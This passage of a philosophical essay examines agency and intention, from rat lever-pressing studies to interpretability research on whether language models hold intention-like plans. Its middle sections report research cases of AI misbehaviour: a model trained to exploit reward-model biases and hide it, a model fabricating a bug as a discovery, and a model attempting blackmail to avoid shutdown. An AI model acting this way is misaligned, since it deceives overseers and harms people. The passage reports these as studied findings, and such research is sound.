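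This account doesn't require plans or decisions, and it explains why a bird seems to have reasons of its own in a way that a thermostat doesn't. But it has the surprising result that a spider that could walk without having learned to would have no more reasons of its own than the moth, even though it guides its legs. Dretske could accept this and say he was explaining behaviour that happens for reasons, which is only part of what animals do.

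### Predicting behaviour from its goals

Daniel Dennett thought it was a mistake to look for one special kind of inner cause. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We can use the laws of physics, assume that it will work as its designer meant it to, or work out what it ought to believe and want and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. He called the third method the intentional stance. People use it when they play chess against a computer, because they can't trace what its circuits are doing but can expect it to protect its queen.

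For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires. He included thermostats, though he thought little could be said about what they believe. To exclude things like a lectern, he required that we learn something from the stance that we couldn't easily learn otherwise. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes it is in the best possible place, but we already know lecterns don't move by themselves.

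According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the causal theory reject the intentional stance approach. They think something has beliefs and desires only if it has internal states that represent the world in the right way. The entry also mentions a classic experiment in which people described moving geometrical shapes as if the shapes had desires and intentions. People find the intentional stance natural even when it is plainly wrong, so finding it natural is no evidence that it is right.

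Frankfurt's spider, whose legs are moved by a boy pulling strings, raises a further difficulty for Dennett. If the boy is skilful enough, we could correctly predict every movement of the legs by supposing that the spider wants to reach the wall, even though the spider isn't doing anything. Dennett could answer that our predictions work only because of the boy and would fail as soon as he dropped the strings. That seems correct, but to give this answer Dennett has to consider where the behaviour comes from as well as how well we can predict it.

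### Minimal agency

Pacherie also asks what conditions simple forms of behaviour must meet to count as genuine agency. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed conditions for what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "minimal agency". On their account, an agent must maintain its own separation from its surroundings, as a cell does by building its membrane. It must also actively adjust its exchanges with those surroundings, and these adjustments must be able to go well or badly for the agent itself, normally by helping or failing to keep it alive.

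A bacterium swimming towards sugar can meet these conditions. It swims in the same direction for longer when the concentration of sugar is rising, and the sugar gives it the energy to keep swimming. A thermostat doesn't meet them, because it is no better off in a warm room. Nobody has to suppose that the bacterium represents the sugar, let alone intends to reach it.

This account explains how a goal can belong to a creature and not to its designer, but it is less useful for identifying which of the creature's movements are actions. A person's pupils also adjust to the surroundings in a way that helps to keep the person alive, but this adjustment is not an action. The British philosopher John Hyman's account of action could fill this gap without mentioning intentions. It requires an animal's cognitive and motor processes to work together. *On Action and Integration* (2025) objects that some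 mental actions, perhaps including multiplying two numbers in one's head, need not involve the motor system.

### Whether anyone is doing anything

A critic could accept all these accounts as descriptions of behaviour and still deny that they describe anything an agent *does*. O'Brien develops this worry by adding one capacity at a time to a simple creature. She starts with a bee that flies towards nectar whenever it senses some, even if an obvious barrier is in the way. We might make the bee more flexible by letting it revise its information and giving it something like a desire, which weakens when the nectar is out of reach. But O'Brien says that if the bee's biology supplies the desire and its surroundings switch the desire on and off, the bee still seems to be a "site" of causal processes rather than their source.

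O'Brien imagines a computer in which, given certain information, a desire-like state has an 80% chance of being suppressed and a 20% chance of producing behaviour. Because of this element of chance, neither the computer's designer nor its surroundings fully determine what it will do, but it still isn't clear that the computer itself controls anything.

This is a serious objection to the claim that every system with a goal is an agent, but it doesn't show that an intention is what's missing. Critics of the causal theory make the same complaint about human beings. They say that if a person's desire causes an intention, and the intention causes an arm to move, the account leaves out the agent. Giving the bee an intention would only add another state to what happens inside it. Mele replies on behalf of the causal theory that the agent is just the human being who acts, not something further inside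 them. If that is a good reply for people, it is hard to see why a spider couldn't be the agent when it moves its own legs.

The critic may instead mean the ability to recognise reasons. O'Brien compares a cat with a child. The cat stalks a pigeon, notices a large dog, retreats, and watches to see whether the dog will leave. The child reaches for an apple, sees her friend frown, and stops because she thinks it would be wrong to take it. The child can see that she has a choice and that others could criticise her for what she does, while the cat, as O'Brien imagines it, simply finds the pigeon attractive and the dog frightening. O'Brien suggests that a useful category of agent may still include both. The differences between them matter a great deal for deciding whom to blame, but less for deciding whether the cat is stalking the pigeon.

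### Rats that stop pressing the lever

We can't tell by watching the cat whether it stalks the pigeon because it wants to eat it or because the sight of a pigeon simply triggers stalking. Psychologists can distinguish these possibilities in rats. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), the Cambridge researchers Adams and Dickinson (Christopher Adams, not the philosopher) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed it.

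After this training, the researchers taught some rats to dislike the food they had earned by pressing, by making them ill when they ate it. Other rats learned to dislike the second food instead. The researchers then gave all the rats access to the lever but no food. The rats that disliked the food they had earned pressed less than the others.

The design rules out simpler explanations. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats had no lever to press while they were learning to dislike the food, so they couldn't learn that pressing was followed by illness. Because no food came during the test, they couldn't learn then that pressing produced something nasty. If the sight of the lever had triggered pressing, the two groups should have pressed equally often. The rats seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces this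 food and that this food is unpleasant.

In an outcome-devaluation test, psychologists classify behaviour as goal-directed if it declines when its outcome loses value, provided that the animal has learned that the behaviour produces the outcome. Otherwise they classify it as a habit. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 pellets passed the test, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing the lever even though they now disliked the food. Rats are also more likely to form habits if a press produces food only after an unpredictable interval than if more presses bring more food. Researchers have found it harder to turn human actions into habits through extra training alone, and Sanne de Wit and her colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018.

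This test gives "goal-directed" a narrower meaning than it has in the case of the spider. Even a rat that presses from habit will find its way to the lever from different parts of the cage and adjust its paw until the lever goes down. Its behaviour is directed at pressing the lever, but no longer at getting food. The test also shows a difference that Dretske's account leaves out. In Adams's 1982 study, learning gave the lever its influence over both groups of rats, but only those with less training were still sensitive to what the food was worth to them.

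None of these results depends on whether rats have intentions. A rat that stops pressing needs information about what the lever does and something like a desire for the food. It needn't have settled on pressing in advance, or given up any other plan in order to press. The experiment is good evidence against the second claim, unless we call any combination of information and desire an intention. In that case we would need another word for what the woman acquires when she decides to resign.

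People who have intentions can also fail the test. Suppose the woman's only reason for resigning was her manager. If the manager left on Thursday and she sent the letter on Friday anyway, she would be carrying out a decision, but she would fail the test just like the rats that went on pressing.

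## Whether plans inside language models work as intentions

Psychologists could only infer from a rat's lever-pressing what the rat had learned about its food. Researchers can study a language model's internal activity as well as its behaviour, because that activity consists of numbers they can record and change. In the preprint "Intention-like representations in language models?", the philosopher Iwan Williams asks whether anything researchers have found inside these models works as an intention does in a person.

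Williams compares two kinds of internal state with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions, and in his abstract (PhilPeople, *Iwan Williams*) he calls the result "mixed". He explained the properties in an interview (AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *#26 Iwan Williams*). An intention directs behaviour rather than describing how things are, as a belief does. It may concern the next second or next summer. It may be as detailed as a dance step or as vague as getting a well-paid job. It commits a person to one option, and it interacts with the person's other plans in the ways Bratman described. Williams doesn't treat the list as a definition. He expects some states to have only a few of these properties, or to have them to some degree, and he thinks that specifying which ones may be more informative than just saying whether a state is an intention.

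For every token in a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, which its layers revise in turn. The last layer's version determines how likely each possible next token is. Researchers say that a pattern in these numbers represents something, such as rabbits, if it carries information about that thing and the model's later calculations use that information.

### Directive function

If someone writes "rich, poor, young, old, big, small" and then "up", a language model will normally continue with "down", although nobody has told it to give opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2024) traced this effect to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Together these heads carry a compact representation of the task, which the researchers called a function vector. They extracted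 the vector for opposites and added it to the model's activity in a text with no examples. When the text was just "common", the model output "rare". They also found vectors for translating English into Spanish and for naming a country's capital.

The vector clearly causes the behaviour, but it is less clear whether the vector directs it. The vector could represent a description of the list ("these are opposites") or an instruction ("give the opposite"), and either could lead a system that continues whatever pattern it is given to output "rare". Williams adds that a model processes the whole prompt before it outputs anything, and a function vector may be active during that stage, when it can affect only the model's other internal states. He suggests that the same vector might serve as a description at one stage and an instruction at another.

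His other doubt concerns what philosophers call proper function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Similarly, a state may cause behaviour without having the function of directing it. During the first stage of training, when a model only predicts human writing, a function vector develops because it improves the predictions. Its power to steer the model's own output might be a side effect, like the thumping. When developers later train the model on scored samples of its own output, they strengthen the states that led to high-scoring text, so directing output may then be the function of those states.

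This objection is stronger against models that have had only the first kind of training than against current AI agents, which have usually had both. The later training also resembles Dretske's example of the young bird, whose perception of a wing pattern comes to control its behaviour because of what happened when it acted. But to apply this reply to a particular vector, researchers would have to show that the later training produced or preserved that vector.

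Anscombe's shopping list suggests another way to look for a directive function, by asking where the mistake lies when an intention and an act don't match. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment on a similar mismatch. Researchers ask a model for the first word that comes to mind on reading a sentence about a painting, and fill in "bread" as its answer. When they then ask whether it meant to say that, the model typically replies that the word was an accident. In a second version, the researchers insert the model's own representation of bread into its activity from before the answer. The model then tends to accept the word as its own, and may offer a reason for it.

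The reply therefore seems to depend partly on a comparison between the word and an earlier internal state. In this respect the model resembles the woman who clicks "send" by mistake and knows that she meant to save a draft. But the results would be the same if the model were comparing the word with what it had expected, not with what it had intended. A man who hiccups mid-sentence can tell that he didn't intend the noise, but he also didn't expect it. Any reason the model gives for choosing "bread" is false, because the researchers chose the word.

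### Distance in time

A function vector takes effect almost at once. In their 2025 study of rhyme, researchers at Anthropic asked whether Claude ever works towards something further ahead. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have produced the second line word by word and found a rhyme only at the end, or started from a rhyme and worked towards it. The researchers broke Claude's activity down into features, each representing something fairly specific. Williams explains that a feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before Claude began the second. The feature made "rabbit" a more likely ending and also influenced the words leading up to it.

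Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, confirmed this kind of looking ahead with a new method, the Jacobian lens. Let h_ℓ be the list of numbers at layer ℓ for some token. A small change in h_ℓ alters the final layer, both for that token and for later ones. The researchers measured these effects over a thousand texts and averaged them into a matrix:

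J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position of the token, t′ is the position at which they measured the effect, and E means the average. To examine a particular h_ℓ, they multiply it by this matrix and convert the result into words:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final layer's output into a score for each token. Norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The result is a ranked list of the words that this activity tends to make the model output, now or later. The averaging picks out words that the activity promotes in many contexts, not only the present one.

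When the first line of a couplet was "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The researchers then replaced the component of the activity that represented "fight" with the one that represented "light", and changed nothing else. The line now ended "morning light". The word before the rhyme had also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the planned ending must have influenced the words leading up to it.

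In both poems the model's plan reaches only one line ahead. The woman who decided on Wednesday to resign on Friday kept her intention through two nights' sleep. An AI agent working on a task for a whole day usually keeps its plan as text that the model reprocesses along the way, which is more like a diary than a memory. Williams thinks the case for distance in time is fairly strong, but he leaves open how far ahead these representations can reach.

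Training can give a model an aim that lasts much longer. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the software that scores its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The model had also been trained to conceal this. At the start of its answers, the lens showed "reward" and "bias", even on questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim. However, an aim that is present whatever the model is doing resembles a trait such as vanity more than an intention to do something on Friday.

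### Abstraction

"Rabbit" is a specific target, whereas the vector for opposites leaves the output open until there is a word to apply it to. Gurnee and colleagues found a similarly open representation in a simple game. They showed Claude a history of choices between A and B, the latest of which was A, and told it that the outcome had made it either happy or sad. Claude had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then answer with one letter. The lens showed words such as "repeat" after the happy outcome and "switch" after the sad one, and swapping the two sets of representations reversed the answer in both versions. "Switch" doesn't specify a letter until the model combines it with the fact that the last choice was A. People's plans leave similar gaps, as when the woman decides to resign before she knows what her letter will say.

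Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a limit to this abstraction. They extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The two were nearly orthogonal, meaning that their directions in the model's activity were almost unrelated. By contrast, a person who means to give the opposite of a word has the same intention whether she says it aloud or ticks a box. The researchers also identified "concept vectors", which are more stable when the format changes. Models therefore seem to have some abstract representations, but function vectors, the ones best known for setting a task, depend heavily on the question's format.

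### Planning

People who intend an end usually look for means to it, and something similar happened in the rhyme study. According to Williams, a representation of the need to rhyme with "it" activated several rhyming words, including "rabbit", and "rabbit" then constrained the rest of the line. He considers this stronger evidence for planning than anything in the work on function vectors.

Models can also work through intermediate steps without writing them down. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Neither the sentence nor the answer contains the word "spider", but the lens showed it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar replacements on 50 prompts, and the answer matched the new intermediate step in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5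 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These exchanges might have worked only because the representation of a spider already contains a trace of the number 8. To check this, the researchers also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the intermediate steps took effect about 17% earlier in the sequence of layers than exchanging the answers, as we would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

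Gurnee and colleagues argue that the words the lens reveals belong to a small, privileged set of representations. They liken this set to the "global workspace" in one theory of consciousness, where a little of the brain's information becomes available for reasoning and speech. When they removed the ten strongest of these representations at each token, Claude could still write fluently and classify texts, but its accuracy on multi-step questions fell to nearly zero in the most severe version of the test. They also asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying out an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven", while the copied sentence contained no sign of the sum. In Schutz's terms this looks like a covert performance, as when someone does a sum in their head while washing up.

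The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop global workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they call the findings clear signs of "access to a covert deliberation space". But working out how many legs a spider has is not deliberation about what to do. The game with A and B comes closer, although the instructions told the model which options to consider. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors say only that models might use these representations to assess options in light of their goals.

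Finding a plan also isn't the same as adopting it, as the household robot's three possible routes to the shop illustrated.

### Commitment

Williams thinks that these plans resemble human intentions least in their lack of commitment. At the end of the line about the carrot, Claude's activity represents "rabbit" alongside rival endings such as "habit", and all of them seem to influence the words that follow. Because words are selected partly at random, the poem might end in "rabbit" seven times out of ten and in something else the other three. Since an intention should exclude its rivals, Williams concludes that these representations bias the outcome without committing the model to it. The model resembles Bratman's video-game player, who tries to hit each of two targets without intending to hit either.

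*Intention Collapse* (2026) uses "intention" more broadly, to mean the rich internal state a model builds before it answers. It predicts that researchers should be able to recover from this state facts and lines of reasoning that never appear in the answer. If so, the state is more like Tuesday's weighing-up than Wednesday's decision, because it may still contain possibilities that the answer excludes.

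The random selection of words can't be the whole problem, because the rival endings would still be active beforehand even if the model always chose the likeliest token. People who have made up their minds can also feel drawn to the options they rejected, so whether a rival ending could still be chosen matters more than whether it is active. Once the poem has reached "His hunger was like a starving", "habit" makes little sense as an ending. By then the model is more or less committed to "rabbit", but because of the text it has already produced rather than an earlier decision.

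A model's internal activity can settle sharply on one of two alternatives. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries. If e_A and e_B are the numbers with which the model first represents countries A and B, the blend was:

e = (1 − α)·e_B + α·e_A

As α rose from 0 to 1, activity in the early layers followed the mixture smoothly. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to the pattern for one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold. The switch settles what a word refers to, as happens when a listener hears a word in a noisy room, but it leaves open what to do about it.

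What the lens shows can also change quickly. When a list of eight animals continued with colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals. An intention ought to survive a change of subject, although nothing in the task required the model to keep representing the animals.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) gives a more general reason for doubt. Commitment to a plan can make a person miss a better one. On the paper's account, chatbots choose roughly whatever would score best according to a reward model, a program that rates possible replies, and it isn't clear that choosing this way commits them to any particular outcome. However, developers normally use the reward model in training, and the finished chatbot doesn't use it to choose each word. Training could produce a system that sticks to its plans if doing so earns high scores, much as Bratman thought planning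 benefits people.

Huang, Cao and colleagues measure something different in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (October 2026). They gave AI agents 100 problems in which the agents had to reach a coin in a named room without knowing how the nine rooms connected. "Aggressive" agents guessed the missing connections, planned the whole route and replanned only when a move failed. "Conservative" agents planned only over what they had observed. Both kinds solved about the same number of problems, but the conservative agents made far fewer failed attempts. Some aggressive agents also received statistics about the layout, for instance that one room lay west of another 83% of the time. These agents needed about 40% fewer calls to the language model than the conservative agents, and they tended to treat the statistics almost as facts.

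"Commitment" here means how far a plan relies on what the agent hasn't observed. A walker who takes an unmapped shortcut is therefore more committed than one who keeps to mapped paths, even if she turns back at the first puddle and the other never turns back. The researchers also told the agents which strategy to follow and when to replan. Their results show the drawbacks of each strategy, but not whether a model resists reopening a question it has settled.

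Cohen and Levesque's agents may drop a goal that they recognise as impossible. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues (2026) tested whether systems built on language models can tell when a goal is impossible. They ran 1,800 trials with four models on 50 tasks, ten of which had no solution. The systems recognised the unsolvable tasks less than 10% of the time, and they almost never gave up on a solvable one.

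This looks like fanatical commitment, but an agent can also carry on because it hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. The best system that wrote out a complete plan in advance solved 78% of the solvable tasks, while the best that acted step by step solved only 40%. The step-by-step systems changed the state of the task far more often than they inspected it, and most of their failures came from attempting an action that wasn't possible at that point. An agent that doesn't check its circumstances can hardly find out that its goal is out of reach. Today's strongest models may well do better, since success varied more between models than between prompting methods, and one of the four models was the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

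Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had an agent navigate a two-dimensional grid and compared its moves with the best possible ones. Its performance varied with the grid's difficulty, but changes that didn't affect the difficulty made little difference. This is evidence that the agent's behaviour was directed at the goal and didn't depend on one familiar layout. It isn't evidence of commitment, because behaviour can be goal-directed without commitment, as when a spider walks round a stone.

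### Whether written reasoning is deliberation

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text were the deliberation that produces the answer, we could follow that deliberation by reading it.

Some of the model's reasoning takes place in the text it writes. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest lens representations, Claude's performance on mathematical word problems fell much less if it wrote out the steps than if it answered directly. They suggest that writing the steps down means the model doesn't have to hold them internally. Pencil and paper help a person do long multiplication in the same way, and the written working is part of the calculation rather than a report of it.

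In other cases, what a model writes doesn't match what happens inside it. Dehaene and Naccache mention an earlier finding by Anthropic's researchers that a model's explanation of how it added two numbers has little to do with how it reached the total. People's after-the-fact explanations are often misleading too, so the finding doesn't show much about reasoning that comes before an answer.

A more worrying experiment concerns choices with no accepted right answer, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. Gurnee and colleagues found out which outcome Sonnet 4.5 preferred, then wrote the start of its answer so that it chose the other one. Immediately afterwards the lens showed a strong "BUT", yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected. When the researchers started the answer with a factual mistake, or with a preference that plainly didn't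 suit the person in question, the model defended the wrong answer only 3% of the time. Someone who read only the model's argument for the rejected option would naturally take it for the reasoning behind the choice, although the researchers had made that choice.

In tests before Claude Opus 4.6's release, Anthropic asked the model to find a bug in an operating system's core, and it failed. It then turned to planting a bug and presenting it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" where the plan changed and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word connected with deception. "Fake" stayed prominent while the model went back and forth between the fabrication and trying honestly once more. The model's text revealed only part of this process, which is closer to the woman's deliberation in the bath than the arithmetic was.

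A model's written reasoning can also report something that influences its behaviour. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down that day was having an affair. It wrote that the situation was a test in 71% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180. When the researchers removed its representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional", it called the situation a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The model's written recognition of the test was therefore partly responsible for its restraint, or at least came from the same internal states. In most of the altered runs it still refused, reasoning that blackmail was wrong in any case.

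Anscombe connected acting intentionally with being able to answer the question "Why?". Gurnee and colleagues found that training a model's answers can also change its behaviour. They trained a model to express ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, though they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Removing the representations that the training had added undid most of the improvement. What the model is disposed to say therefore overlaps with what guides its behaviour, though the forced choices show that the two can differ.

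It seems best to treat a model's written reasoning as part of its deliberation, but not as a full record of it. A woman who lists reasons for and against resigning is deliberating on paper, but her list may leave out the humiliating meeting that actually determines her decision.

### Evidence from inside and evidence from behaviour

Williams lists what intentions characteristically do and looks for internal states that do the same. Friedman and Duede, in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* (2026), discuss a stricter version, which they call the "Common-Sense Methodology". Researchers list the features and functions of beliefs, desires and intentions separately. If an internal state satisfies only the list for intentions, they conclude that it is an intention. Friedman and Duede argue that the methods for examining a model's insides are too fragile to support such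 conclusions on their own, and that researchers must anchor them in the model's behaviour.

One of the workspace experiments gives us a reason to agree. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and other languages, with four kinds of task. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all four. They then replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". Claude now said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The same representation was present throughout but affected only some of the behaviour, and the researchers could discover this only by checking what the model did.

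Another limitation is that the lens is designed to detect concepts that a single token can name, so it could easily miss something like "resign on Friday". The representations it identifies also account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. But the findings don't depend entirely on Anthropic's own models, because Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of them on a model whose internal settings are public.

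Butlin and his co-authors accept that the lens picks out representations that a model can report and reason with. They are less sure that these representations form a unified stream, in which they influence one another through shared mechanisms. This matters for intentions because the woman's decision to resign could rule out leading the six-month project only if her thinking connected the two plans. If a model handles each plan with a separate mechanism, one plan may be unable to rule out another.

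An experiment on commitment could combine both kinds of evidence. Researchers could let an AI agent choose between two equally good routes, give it no instructions about sticking to its choice, and then make the other route very slightly better. If switching had no downside, an agent with only a preference would switch, while one that had decided might well carry on. If the agent carried on, but no longer did so when the researchers removed its internal representation of the choice, we would have a much better reason to call that representation an intention. The researchers would also have to keep the choice out of the text that the model processes, because otherwise the agent might carry on only because it could read its earlier choice there.

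## Whether the outputs of AI agents are intentional performances

A language model's outputs affect other people, whatever goes on inside it. Suppose that on Thursday evening the woman makes three requests to an AI agent. She asks for a short story, and it writes one in which a clerk called Clara decides to resign by email. She asks how to resign, and it writes a plan to find the manager's address, draft the letter and send it at nine on Friday. Then she tells it to go ahead. It outputs a tool call containing the address and the letter, and a mail program sends the letter.

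### A story, a plan and a tool call

The model produces all three outputs one token at a time, but they look quite different in Schutz's terms. The story resembles phantasy. Clara's resolve belongs to the imagined scene and takes Schutz's quotation marks, and no reader expects an email. Writing the story may still be a performance, as the novelist's imagining of a quarrel was, if an AI agent can carry out projects at all.

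The plan resembles a project, because it starts from the letter as already sent and works back to the steps. If the woman means to follow it herself, the project is hers, and the agent has only drafted it, as a solicitor might. If the agent wrote the plan in order to carry it out, the project is closer to being the agent's own, but it still lacks a fiat. Some products then wait for the user to approve the plan, and she gives the fiat by clicking a button.

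The tool call resembles what Schutz calls working, because it changes the outer world and nobody can take the letter back once the manager has read it. Schutz also required bodily movement, but the patient who speaks through a brain implant already gave us a reason to drop that requirement.

An outside effect isn't enough, however. Suppose Clara's story includes, word for word, the tool call that sent her email, and badly written software mistakes it for a real request. An email would go out by accident, just as an implant might accidentally voice a sentence its user had decided to keep to herself. An effect may not be necessary either. Developers often test agents with imitation tools that only return a plausible reply. An agent that outputs the right call to an imitation mail program hasn't sent anything. If it was doing something, it was trying to send an email, as James's patient tried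 to raise his arm.

So whether a tool call is working depends on how it came about, particularly whether the system selected it because it would get the letter sent.

### Role play

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues suggested in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a part the whole time. Developers train a model to continue text in the voice of a helpful assistant, but it can also use the voice of a pirate or a murderer. If the assistant is a character like Clara, then "I'll send it now" is also a line spoken in character.

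In an example from Shanahan and his colleagues, a chatbot playing twenty questions may say that it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If the user asks it to give its final answer again, it may name a different object that also fits all its answers to the questions. A person who played like this would be cheating. By contrast, if an agent writes "teapot" in its private reasoning before the first question, its later answers can depend on what it wrote.

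Someone playing a part can still act intentionally. The actor who thrusts his sword through the curtain as Hamlet isn't trying to kill anybody, because his project is to put on a show. He would stop if he saw a stagehand's shoes under the curtain. To show that an AI agent is only pretending to send the email, we would have to find that it has a project like the actor's. One candidate is the goal of pleasing the user, which Goldstein and Levinstein mention in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* as a possible explanation of a model's changing behaviour. But an agent with that goal would actually be sending the email, in order to please the user, much as a human assistant might. If the agent has no such project, saying that it is playing a part doesn't tell us whether it sent the email on purpose.

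### Learning from later results

A system can select an output for the sake of its consequences only if it is sensitive to them. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that this depends on how the system learned. He contrasts AlexNet, which learned to label photographs, with DQN, which learned to play Atari games. During training, AlexNet labelled a picture and then received the correct label, and its answer did not affect which picture came next. DQN received only the change in its score, and each of its moves affected what it would see next. To play well, it had to learn moves that earned no points immediately but made points available later.

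DQN keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this difference:

R + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number that reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose such a system earns 10 points for sending a letter and nothing for looking up the address. Once it has learned that sending is worth 10, its estimate for looking up the address starts to rise, because that step leads to a situation where it can send the letter. If γ is 0.9, the estimate rises towards 9.

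Butlin calls behaviour instrumental when a system produces it because it contributes to good results over a series of steps. On his account, something is an agent if it produces outputs in response to its inputs because it has learned to, through a process sensitive to that contribution. A robot whose programmers give it the best route through a maze isn't an agent, since it hasn't learned anything.

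Engineers could train a second system to copy DQN by showing it the correct move for every situation. Butlin denies that the copy would be an agent, because its learning did not depend on the results of its own moves. The two systems might always play identically, even though only DQN was acting. Butlin accepts this surprising consequence, just as Dretske accepted that a creature's history helps to determine whether it has reasons of its own.

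In 2022, Butlin concluded that models trained only to predict text are not agents, because their outputs in training don't affect their later inputs. He noted that developers already trained some of them further with rewards. Current AI agents have usually had such training, often on tasks with many steps, where rewards for the result reinforce the steps that led to it. This training seems to make them agents by Butlin's standard. According to lecture slides from Sorbonne Université, he accepted in 2024 that many agents built on language models are genuine agents.

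### Acting for reasons

A rat that presses a lever from habit may be an agent in this sense too, so the standard is well below that for intentional action. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that some artificial systems meet a higher standard. They use a model of their environment to predict the outcomes of their available actions, and choose on that basis. He thinks we may reasonably call this acting for reasons.

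Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, objects that this shows only a sophisticated kind of goal-directed behaviour. A person's brain also calculates the results of possible hand movements, but the person can't reflect on or experience these calculations, and we wouldn't normally call them the person's reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. Its beliefs must be able to combine with different goals and change in response to evidence. He offers these conditions as sufficient, and leaves open whether there are less demanding ways of having reasons. There probably are, because a four-year-old who hides the car keys has a reason for hiding them, even if she can't yet think about it as a reason.

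Dung compares agents on five dimensions, one of which is acting for reasons. The table's third column gives his view of chatbots that can only output text, and the fourth shows how his dimensions apply to the agent that sends the woman's letter.

| Dimension | What it involves | Chatbot without tools | AI agent with email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking an outcome in many situations and despite disturbances | Present to some degree | Present, if it looks for another address when the first one fails |
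| Autonomy | Starting to act without being prompted, and relying on what it has learned | Waits for a prompt | Waits for a prompt, unless other software starts it |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | Absent | Present, as long as the mail program works |
| Planning | Taking steps now for the sake of later results | Limited, if it can't carry anything over between conversations | Greater, if it can keep track of a long task |
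| Acting for reasons | Having beliefs and being able to reflect on reasons | Open | Open |

With such a profile, we don't have to decide whether a cat is more of an agent than a chess program, because each may score higher on some dimensions. But Dung's treatment of efficacy seems to give too much weight to physical movement. He reserves a high efficacy score for systems that act directly on the physical world, and he says that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy. Yet ending someone's employment by letter has a greater effect than moving a cup with a robot, and some people who can barely move have resigned from jobs.

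### Choice and stability

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) argues that a system has free will if we have good explanatory reasons to regard it as having goals and beliefs, more than one option, and control over what it does. For example, if someone raises an arm in a committee meeting, saying that they intended to vote for the motion explains this better than a complete description of their neurons would. List also responds to the common claim that an AI agent can't choose anything because it merely runs an algorithm. He answers that a similar argument would show that people can't choose either, since their cells merely follow physical laws.

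List argues that what is possible for a system depends on the level at which we describe it, so a program can meet the requirement of more than one option even if its exact state settles its next output. The state of every circuit may leave only one thing for the woman's agent to do next. But an explanation of its choice would mention only its instructions, information and goal, and these may be compatible with either sending the letter now or checking the address first. On List's view, the agent can therefore have options even if its tokens aren't selected at random.

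He explains control with two conditions. The committee member controls the vote if they wouldn't have raised their arm without the intention, and if, given the intention, they would also have raised it in similar circumstances. The second condition is hard for language models to meet, because a slight change of wording can alter what they do. If an agent sends the letter when the woman writes "please email this" but only comments on its style when she writes "could you email this?", the goal of getting the letter sent doesn't explain much of its behaviour.

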